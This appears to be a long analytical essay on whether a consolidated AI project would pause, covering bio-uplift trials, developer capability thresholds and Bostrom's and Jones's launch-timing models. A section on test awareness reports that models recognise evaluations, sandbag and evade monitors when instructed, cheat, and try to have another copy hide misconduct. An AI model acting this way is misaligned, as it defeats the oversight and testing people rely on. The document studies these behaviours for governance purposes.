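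The researchers had chosen completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did not help on this measure, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

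Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (lower success with AI) to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

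People can accurately cite the null result from the largest trial of its kind to argue for continuing, or the pooled estimate to argue for stopping. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because the models keep changing. They published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released stronger models in the meantime.

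Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 concerned people with far more skill and money. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones, so that a well-resourced team would not have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but "near the border". It also said that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both findings can be true because a model can speed up an expert team's work without replacing any of the experts.

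The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, part of that ranking may be luck.

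In other exercises, however, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they thought were new, and that it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Five teams used it to draft catastrophic scenarios, and every draft had critical gaps. Anthropic also could not test before release whether the model's biological designs would work.

This last difficulty does not apply to hacking, where OpenAI could run Astra's attacks and see them succeed. Nobody can responsibly build a new pathogen to test whether a model's design works, so conclusive evidence of biological danger may be unobtainable until somebody causes the harm. Three months later Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the successor, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2.

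### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during the test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was aware at significant rates that it was being tested or graded, and that it did not always mention this in its written reasoning. The company therefore also looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity. It also reports that Mythos 5's written reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

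OpenAI's tests of Astra raise the question more sharply. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to break the rules. The model faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, meaning more inclined to act as its developers intend. It also cites a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

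Two days after publishing the honeypot results, OpenAI released Astra along with its *Safety overview* (2026), which reported that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage that the researchers had asked for. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The evidence therefore shows that Astra can hide misbehaviour when asked, but not that it does so unprompted.

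METR had described this problem in June. It found the frequent, clumsy cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because a developer that catches obvious misconduct would probably catch worse. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. One reason for this concern was that OpenAI's incident reports included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says ordinary testing before release cannot settle the matter, because doing so would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

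OpenAI would expect a fall from 56% to zero if its safety training had worked, but METR would expect the same fall from a model that had learned to spot traps. The simulation of everyday tasks makes it more likely that the training worked, but does not settle the question. Systems that monitor for misconduct also raise false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users its safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse or unauthorised behaviour.

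### What a run of passes is worth

Bostrom has a simple model of how much a decision-maker can learn from tests. In his model, developers have just built a system capable of AGI, and the probability that it would cause a catastrophe if launched is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The decision-maker considers all seven equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five on average.

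Such a test can quickly expose a terrible system, but it barely distinguishes between moderate risks. A system with a 10% chance of failing each trial would pass three in a row 73% of the time (0.9³), and one with a 20% chance would do so 51% of the time (0.8³). A decision-maker who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 59% sure of having the safer one after three passes. Reaching 95% would take 25 passes in a row, which even the safer system would manage only 7% of the time.

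The middle column below gives the probability of each risk level after three passed tests, calculated from Bostrom's starting assumptions. It leaves out the safety work that lowers the risk between tests in his model. The last column assumes that the system recognises half of its tests and always passes those.

| True risk of catastrophe | Before testing | After three passes | After three passes, if the system recognises half the tests |
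|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 34.7% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| 80% or more | 42.9% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Average risk | 50% | 9.1% | 23.9% |

If the system passes three tests without recognising any of them as tests, the average risk falls from 50% to 9%. But there is still a 26% chance that the risk is 20% or higher, which few people would accept when boarding an aircraft. If the system recognises half of the tests, the average risk is 24%, and the chance that the true risk is at least 80% is one in seven instead of almost nothing.

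More tests would help, but in Bostrom's model a new one becomes available only when safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, because he counts designing good tests as part of safety work. He expects this work to go fastest just after the system exists and then slow down. In the first of his eight scenarios, new tests arrive after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the next one after six years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares an ideal decision-maker who runs these tests with one who doesn't. In the first scenario, testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 3.9 years to about 5, and the risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, where safety work goes faster in the later years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises slightly, because good results lead the decision-maker to launch sooner. Testing never improves the overall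 outcome by more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. He notes that real tests could also direct safety work to the right problems, and that the tests' value depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### How a fixed threshold becomes a matter of opinion

Developers set capability thresholds in advance to prevent arguments under pressure. But thresholds have to describe abilities that no model yet has and no test yet measures, so their wording is general. Evaluators then choose tests to represent each threshold. When the results are mixed, someone has to decide what the threshold meant.

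Anthropic's CB-2 decision depended on an interpretation of this kind. The threshold refers to the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", but allowed that it might now replace such expertise in a few areas. The threshold does not contain the word "most", so someone who thought that replacing one crucial specialist was enough could have concluded from the same results that the model had crossed it.

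Anthropic also gave less weight to strong test scores, arguing that AI usually does worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports that view. But if Anthropic discounts strong scores and cannot check the model's designs, it is hard to see what result before release would have clearly shown that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

Test scores can also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic set a score that would count as notable performance at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has beaten that score, so passing it no longer distinguishes a new model from an old one.

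Developers do not always reinterpret thresholds in their own favour. OpenAI declared its threshold met even though the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the two expert-led attacks the company described involved one browser and one operating system. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated AI research with one on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and it believes the new wording would cover several of its past models.

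Whether a project pauses also depends on what happens by default when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a project has agreed that a 20% risk of catastrophe is too high, and its system has passed three tests in Bostrom's model. The chance that the true risk is 20% or more is then 26%. If those who want to stop must show that the risk is probably too high, the project continues, because 26% is well below 50%. If those who want to continue must be 95% sure that the risk is acceptable, the project stops, because they are only 74% sure.

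When those who want to stop bear the burden of proof, doubt benefits everyone who gains from continuing. Those who gain include the companies and staff paid to build the system and the officials who promised results. They also include patients who would get new treatments sooner, so not only vested interests benefit. Doubt disadvantages people who would bear the harm but share little of the benefit.

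The burden of proof also affects how much people want to find out. If unclear evidence lets the project continue, its leaders have little reason to fund more precise tests. Critics need the project's permission to run their own tests. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that nobody should treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

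Companies do sometimes take on the burden of proof. OpenAI began its August slowdown on Astra before it had proof of danger. Anthropic treats a model as strong as Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it finds compelling evidence to the contrary. It also added new filters for advanced biology to the public version of Mythos 5, although it had judged the model to be below CB-2. These precautions caused some delay, lost revenue and inconvenience. No developer has yet had to decide whether unclear evidence justifies halting its main work for many months, and the pressure to interpret that evidence as reassuring would be much greater then.

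### Time to build better tests

Supporters of a single project can reply that some of the evidence is clear. Astra's attacks on previously unknown flaws were unmistakable, and so was the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Where the evidence is unclear, a project without rivals can keep the system contained and work on better tests until the evidence is clearer. OpenAI replaced a doubtful test in a few weeks while under pressure from competitors, and a project without that pressure could take a year to do so.

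With more time, a single project could, for example, run a larger version of the biology trial. At the low success rates that Hong and colleagues observed, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results would also stay relevant for longer, because during a pause the model that participants used would still be the most advanced one when the results came in. If member governments insisted, outside evaluators could have the deep access to internal systems that METR asks for.

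This is a good reply for dangers that people can check directly, such as hacking. For others, more time may not help, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it recognises its tests, and a year of work might not produce one. Bostrom's model assumes a burst of fast progress once researchers can study the real system, which he presents as plausible but not as a finding. If the burst is small, the extra tests arrive slowly and the decision-maker learns little from a long pause.

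Even if a project waits for clear evidence before releasing a system, the system can do harm while evaluators are still working out how dangerous it is. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. Keeping a model locked up is safer than using it, but a project learns less from a model that it never lets do anything realistic.

Most importantly, the project would have to decide to pause before it had better tests, using the same unclear evidence that the pause is supposed to improve. Its leaders would have to accept doubt as reason enough to wait, knowing what they would give up but not how much they would learn. Without rivals, they would give up less by waiting, but they would still need a way to decide how much waiting is worth.

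## How long a planner without rivals would choose to wait

Suppose one person controls the world's only frontier AI project, has no voters or allies to satisfy, and counts the interests of every living person equally. This planner can pause without losing a race, but people will keep dying during the pause, and some of them might have lived if a more capable AI had arrived sooner.

The fourth premise is that the people in charge will judge a pause worthwhile. If even this planner would sometimes continue without pausing, the premise could fail for reasons other than politics.

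Bostrom has worked through the planner's problem in the most detail. He asks when to launch superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people, though he deliberately does not define either it or AGI exactly. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only effects on people who already exist. He also writes as if somebody could set the launch date, which is unrealistic in a race but close to the position of a consolidated project.

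### What a day of delay costs

While a project waits, people lose the medical, economic and other benefits of AI. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. He argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so anyone who lived to see it could expect a much longer life. He does not assume that it would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, but each day of delay means that another 170,000 people do not live to see it. If he is right, the money lost on idle chips hardly matters, since an idle one-gigawatt site loses about $13.6 million a day, or $80 for each of those deaths.

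He compares the choice to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient can put off the operation in the hope of a better surgeon, but may die waiting.

In his simplest version, the planner can launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of dying would stay at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years of life. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore gives more expected years whenever *x* is below 97%. But a real planner can also delay the launch to make the system safer.

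### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom's timing model has five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Yearly death rate before launch | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| m₁ | Yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1400, or 0.07% |
| p₀ | Probability that a launch today would kill everyone | Varies |
| r | Rate at which safety work lowers that probability | Varies |
| t | Years until launch | The planner chooses |

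If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A yearly cut of 10% gives an *r* of 0.105, and a yearly cut of 50% gives 0.693. The risk at launch is then p₀e^(−rt), and the chance that a person alive today is still alive at that point is e^(−m₀t). Expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years a person lives before the launch. The second multiplies the 1,400 years after a successful launch by the chance of living to see it and the chance that it succeeds. The best date is where a little more waiting neither adds nor removes expected years, so the slope of E(t) is zero. Differentiating, then dividing by e^(−m₀t) and multiplying by m₁, gives

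m₁ − m₀ + (m₀ + r) × p₀e^(−rt) = 0,

which rearranges to

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The left side is the risk at launch. The planner should therefore launch as soon as the risk has fallen to the level on the right. Solving for the date gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the planner should launch at once.

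The rule balances the gains from waiting another year against the losses. In a year, 2.5% of people die, and each loses the 1,400 years of life that a launch might have given them. Everyone else gets a safer launch, and people also live one more ordinary year. The table below shows these gains and losses at the start of the wait, in expected years of life per person for each year of waiting.

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in risk | Gained from a safer launch | Lost through deaths | Best wait |
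|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 194 | 28 | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 10% | 29.5 | 28 | 8 months |
| 5% | 10% | 7.4 | 33 | None |

If the risk starts at 20% and halves each year, the planner would wait 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4%. The bracket comes to 0.2 × 0.718/0.0243, or 5.9, and dividing its logarithm, 1.78, by 0.693 gives the length of the wait.

If safety improves by only 10% a year, the bracket is 1.07 and the wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. The planner then launches at an 18.6% risk of killing everyone, despite having no rival or impatient voters and knowing the odds exactly.

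If the risk starts at 5% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the bracket is 0.27 and the planner launches immediately. Another year of safety work would remove only half a percentage point of risk, and 2.5% of people would die in the meantime.

The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, so a planner who repeats the calculation every year will get the same launch date as long as the inputs stay the same.

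### Slow progress as a reason to launch

The wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast or very slow. The table gives Bostrom's best waits at two starting risks, along with the level of risk at which the planner should launch under his formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
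| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

If progress in reducing risk is very fast, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it quickly. If progress is very slow, the deaths during the wait outweigh the small reduction in risk. The longest waits come from a high starting risk combined with slow but useful progress. For example, with a 99% starting risk and 1% progress a year, the planner waits 35.5 years. With a 99% starting risk and no progress, the planner never launches.

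Suppose a project pauses at 20% risk, expecting to halve the risk every year, and then finds that its research is reducing it by only 1% a year. In the model, that is a reason to end the pause immediately, even though the danger is almost unchanged. MIRI would keep the pause in place. Leaders who agreed on every fact could therefore still disagree about whether to continue a pause when safety research fails.

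### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model values a year of life in the year 3000 the same as one next year. Many people would care less about the distant year, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the centuries that a successful launch might add lose most of their value, while dying soon remains almost as bad as before. Adding the discount rate ρ changes the bracket in the formula to p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁), and the planner waits longer.

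A successful launch might make life better as well as longer. Bostrom models this by counting each year after launch as worth twice a year now, which makes the best launch date earlier. The better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because a more impatient planner wants it to start sooner. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life after launch is no better than now, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life is twice as good.

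Finally, people may value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their lifespan or kill them. Bostrom models this with a utility function in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length, and he takes the function's curvature from studies in health economics. At his middle value for the curvature, a person would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the gamble.

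The table adds these changes one after another.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 50% a year | 20% risk, 10% a year | 50% risk, 10% a year | 5% risk, 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 2.6 years | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | None |
| And life after launch twice as good | 1.9 years | None | 6.7 years | None |
| And risk aversion | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | None |

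At 5% risk and 10% progress, every version of the planner launches immediately. At 20% risk and 10% progress, the wait ranges from zero to 2.6 years depending on the planner's attitudes, so these matter about as much as the facts. Even a risk-averse planner in that case launches at a risk of 17.9%.

### A short pause, late

The model so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely, because researchers now have to study weaker systems and guess how their methods will carry over to stronger ones. Once they have the finished system, they can run it under controlled conditions, probe its failures and use its own abilities to help with the work. For this reason, he assumes an early burst of progress here, as he does in his model of safety tests.

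In one of his scenarios, the finished system already exists. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% falls to 13.9% after 3.6 months, 10.5% after 1.3 years, and only 8.1% after five more years. With the same discounting, better life and risk aversion as before, the planner launches after 1.3 years, when progress slows to 5% a year. The best pause also ends at a slowdown for other starting risks, after 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5% and after 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

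If the planner can also speed up the work before AGI exists, the best course is often to hurry. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the planner skips the five years entirely and then pauses for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles MacAskill's plan to reach AGI sooner and keep the freedom to stop afterwards. It fits less well with proposals to halt at capability thresholds well before AGI, because in Bostrom's scenarios a year of waiting at that stage removes only 5% or 10% of the risk.

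His late pause depends on the assumption that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study the finished system without risk. The Hugging Face break-in makes that assumption doubtful. If studying the system for 3.6 months carried a chance of about 6% or more of causing the catastrophe, it would cancel the gain from cutting the risk at launch from 20% to 13.9%. Anyone who thinks containment is that unreliable has a reason to pause before the system exists, even if safety work goes more slowly then.

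The death rate may also change during a pause, which would change how long the planner would choose to wait. If systems just short of AGI make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build weapons, the planner would wait less. With a 20% starting risk, doubling the death rate once such a system exists shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 0.55 years. If medicine improves sharply without AGI, the planner would wait longer. With a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level expected after a launch.

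A single project could lengthen the wait it would choose by using its chips for medical research during a pause. Bostrom notes that specialised AI applications might deliver medical advances without a full launch. He also points out that most of these gains would come slowly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

### Which background risk to count

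The formula depends heavily on m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, and 2.5% is too high for the near future. Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but deaths are not spread evenly over those years, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. A constant 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population.

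Only the current death rate matters for deciding whether to wait a little longer. Using the current rate of 0.75% a year in the formula lengthens the wait at 20% risk and 10% progress from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since death rates among people now alive will rise as they age. At 50% progress a year, the wait grows from 2.6 years to 4.4. With 5% risk and 10% progress, the planner still launches immediately, but only just, because the risk at which it launches drops from 18.6% to 6%.

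Older and younger people would also prefer different launch times, which averages hide. If an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying in the next year and safety improves by 10% a year, that person does best with an immediate launch at any risk below 36%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a launch is supposed to bring, and so by the same rule has no reason to accept any risk yet. Bostrom argues that a planner who gave extra weight to the worst-off would launch earlier, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

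He also cites a simpler 2021 model by Binder, in which the planner cares about humanity's survival but not about individual lifespans. The planner weighs the one-time risk of launching against the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, which a superintelligence might prevent. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch equals that yearly extinction risk. If the extinction risk is *h* and the launch risk falls at a proportional rate *r* per year, this happens when the launch risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*).

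That is Bostrom's rule with m₁ set to zero and m₀ replaced by a different yearly risk, so almost the only difference between the two models is whose survival is at stake. The table uses a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year.

| Yearly risk counted while waiting | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average death rate in Bostrom's model, 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Current share of people dying each year, 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
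| Extinction risk, if 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The last row shows why people who accept the same estimates of AI risk can disagree so much about pausing. Someone mainly worried about losing humanity's whole future would wait decades when someone focused on people now alive would wait months or years. Binder's rule can also justify an early launch if the planner thinks the background danger is large. At a background extinction risk of 1% a year, the launch level rises to about 9%. Officials who feared a nuclear war, or exaggerated such fears, could use the rule to justify hurrying.

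### Trading growth against survival

The other large benefit of advanced AI is higher living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10%, five times the long-run American growth rate, but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the 1% figure. The planner must decide how many years to use the AI before stopping.

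Each year the planner continues brings 10% more consumption and a 1% risk of losing everything, so continuing is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States that ratio is now about six, with a year of life worth some $250,000 and average consumption around $40,000. As people get richer, they value extra goods less and staying alive more, so the ratio rises, and the planner stops when it reaches ten.

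How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. The table shows Jones's results. The last two columns give the largest risk worth taking in a second model, where the whole risk comes at once when the planner adopts the AI. In that model he uses γ = 1.01 instead of 1.

| Curvature γ | Years of use | Cumulative risk accepted | Largest one-time risk, growth only | Largest one-time risk, if AI also halves death rates |
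|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ = 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. With γ = 2, the planner stops using the AI once consumption has risen by 57%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never uses the AI at any of the three values of γ. With γ = 2, even instant, infinite wealth raises the acceptable one-time risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone.

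Longer lives change the answer much more. If AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are measured in the same units because both change people's chances of staying alive, and that extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do. Bostrom's planner is also willing to gamble mainly because of longer lives. A planner who expected AI to make people rich but not longer-lived would accept only a small risk.

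Caring more about the future can make Jones's planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI brings medical gains. If AI would bring infinite wealth and γ = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when there are no medical gains. If AI also halves death rates, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

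Jones's model does not include the option of waiting for a safer system. He notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), addresses the same question of when to continue and when to stop.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, examine the pace of technological progress in general. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes society richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. If policy is good, the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls as technology advances, and faster progress brings the safer period sooner. They add that bad enough policy, or a large enough direct risk from the acceleration itself, could reverse this result.

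This argument weakens the case for pausing at a level of technology that is already dangerous, because a pause there would prolong exposure to the danger. It gives little reason not to pause just before a step that is dangerous in itself, which is the pause most supporters of a consolidated project have in mind.

### Objections to the planner's arithmetic

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since he can always call the results a calculation and not a recommendation. Another complaint is that the models measure well-being and leave out what people want. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. At the very least, he argues, a solid majority of the world's population should consent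 before anyone launches superintelligence.

Bostrom acknowledges that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. He also argues that people's concern for others roughly cancels out, because old people care about their grandchildren and young people care about their parents. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people already living.

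The demand for consent is reasonable, but it applies to long pauses too, since people who die during a pause have not agreed to wait. Many moral views treat killing people as worse than failing to save them, a difference that neither Bostrom nor Jones includes. To proceed, a planner who held such a view would need far better odds than those in the models.

The 97% figure is the risk above which launching immediately would no longer increase average life expectancy, compared with never launching. It depends on treating 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. If people value the longer life *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the highest tolerable risk is 1 − 1/*k*. Someone who values it three times as much would accept a risk of up to 67%, and someone who values it a quarter more would accept up to 20%. Nobody has lived for centuries, so there is no good evidence about the right value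 of *k*. Bostrom's evidence that old people value extra life comes from hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that they want to go on living, but it doesn't show how they would value a thousand years.

In the models, a 20% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity killed. Jones concedes that many people consider extinction worse than the same expected number of deaths, and that this view could lower the acceptable risk. Hardly any government would approve a launch that it knew would kill one person in five. Gambling with everyone's life is different in some ways, but extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild, so it is hard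 to see why the planner should find the gamble easier to accept.

The planner's choice also depends on the assumed medical gains. Bostrom considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years to average remaining lifespan, perhaps because it fails to slow ageing. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 33%. Under his timing formula and 2.5% death rate, the planner at 20% risk and 10% progress waits nearly 11 years instead of 8 months. By contrast, if the new treatments arrived ten years after launch, the launch level would hardly change, because each year of waiting would still delay them by a year.

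### The fourth premise without politics

In the models, when the starting risk is moderate and safety work goes well, pauses of months to a few years are best under most assumptions. The models don't support stopping at every sign of danger or always pressing on. A careful planner would therefore often use the freedom to stop that MacAskill hopes to create. A halt as long as the one MIRI proposes makes sense in these models mainly if the starting risk is very high, or if the planner doubts the medical gains or counts the welfare of future people.

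Where the risk is around 5% and safety improves slowly, the same planner launches without pausing. Supporters of a single project who think 5% is too dangerous therefore cannot rely on removing rivals to get the pause they want. They also have to persuade whoever runs the project to give less weight to lives that earlier treatments might save, or more weight to people not yet born.

A planner running a real project would also have to estimate p₀ and *r* from the kind of evidence that developers now argue over. If the starting risk is 20%, a planner who believes that safety improves by 1%, 10% or 50% a year would launch now, in 8 months or in 2.6 years, respectively. Two officials with the same values and test results could therefore disagree about whether to pause at all, without either being reckless or under pressure.

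## Whether members would count the risk to outsiders and future people

The planner in Bostrom's and Jones's models counts every living person equally. But officials running a joint project would answer to their own governments, and those governments to voters who make up a small minority of the people at risk. Economists call a cost that falls on people with no say in the decision an externality. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river pollutes more than it would if its owner had to drink the water. An AI project owned by nine countries has a similar problem, since most of the profit would go to the owners but a catastrophe could reach anyone.

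### Why members might accept seven times the risk

Suppose a launch brings the world benefits worth *B* if it goes well and harm worth *L* if it goes badly, and the chance *p* that it goes badly is small. A planner for everyone launches if *B* is greater than *pL*, so the highest risk worth taking is *B*/*L*. Now let the members hold a share *s* of the world's people and a share *b* of the benefits. If the harm falls equally on everyone, the members' part of it is *sL*. Members who count only themselves launch if *bB* is greater than *psL*, so they accept any risk up to

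(*b*/*s*) × *B*/*L*,

which is *b*/*s* times what the planner would accept.

The nine founders of the reference project have about 765 million people, or about 9% of the world's 8.2 billion. Under Forethought's published plan, they would hold 67% of the equity, so *b*/*s* is about 7. The founders would therefore go ahead at a risk of about 7% if the planner would stop at 1%.

| Group | Share of people | Share of equity | Risk accepted, as a multiple of the planner's |
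|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 52% | 12 |
| Other eight founders | 5.1% | 15% | 3 |
| All nine founders | 9.3% | 67% | 7 |
| Everyone else, with the free grant of equity | 90.7% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Everyone else, if they also buy the rest | 90.7% | 33% | 0.4 |

The United States would have the strongest reason to continue, and with 52% of the votes it could decide most questions alone, though it would need other founders' support to deploy a model. Even so, a joint project would do better than a national one. If an American project kept all the benefits, the multiple would be 24.

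The founders' multiple could also rise. Companies worth more than $1 trillion may buy some of the 23% of equity reserved for later investors, and most of those companies are American. If they bought all of it, the founders' side would hold 90% and the multiple would approach 10.

These figures treat a share of the equity as a share of the benefits, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Equity pays out profits, but much of the good AI might do would reach people as cheaper goods, new knowledge and cures. The founders' multiple would fall from 7 to 4 if half of the total benefit spread evenly across the world's people, and to 1.6 if nine-tenths did. But the benefits may not spread evenly. The draft treaty promises countries in good standing a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't define one, and medicines have often reached poor countries late. Combination treatment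 for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996 and took most of a decade to reach large numbers of Africans.

Extra money is also worth less to people as they get richer, as in Jones's model, so founders who expected seven times the average gain would probably accept far less than seven times the risk. For large risks, the formula gives impossible results. If the planner would accept a 15% risk, it implies that the founders would accept a risk of more than 100%.

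The multiple also assumes that the harm falls equally, which could make it too low. Suppose an engineered pandemic is half as likely to kill someone in a founding country as someone elsewhere, because hospitals there are better and vaccines arrive sooner. The founders' multiple then doubles to about 14.

### When a catastrophe would kill the members too

Even someone who cares only about Americans has good reason to fear an event that would kill them. Shulman and Thornley make this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Based on published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about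 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

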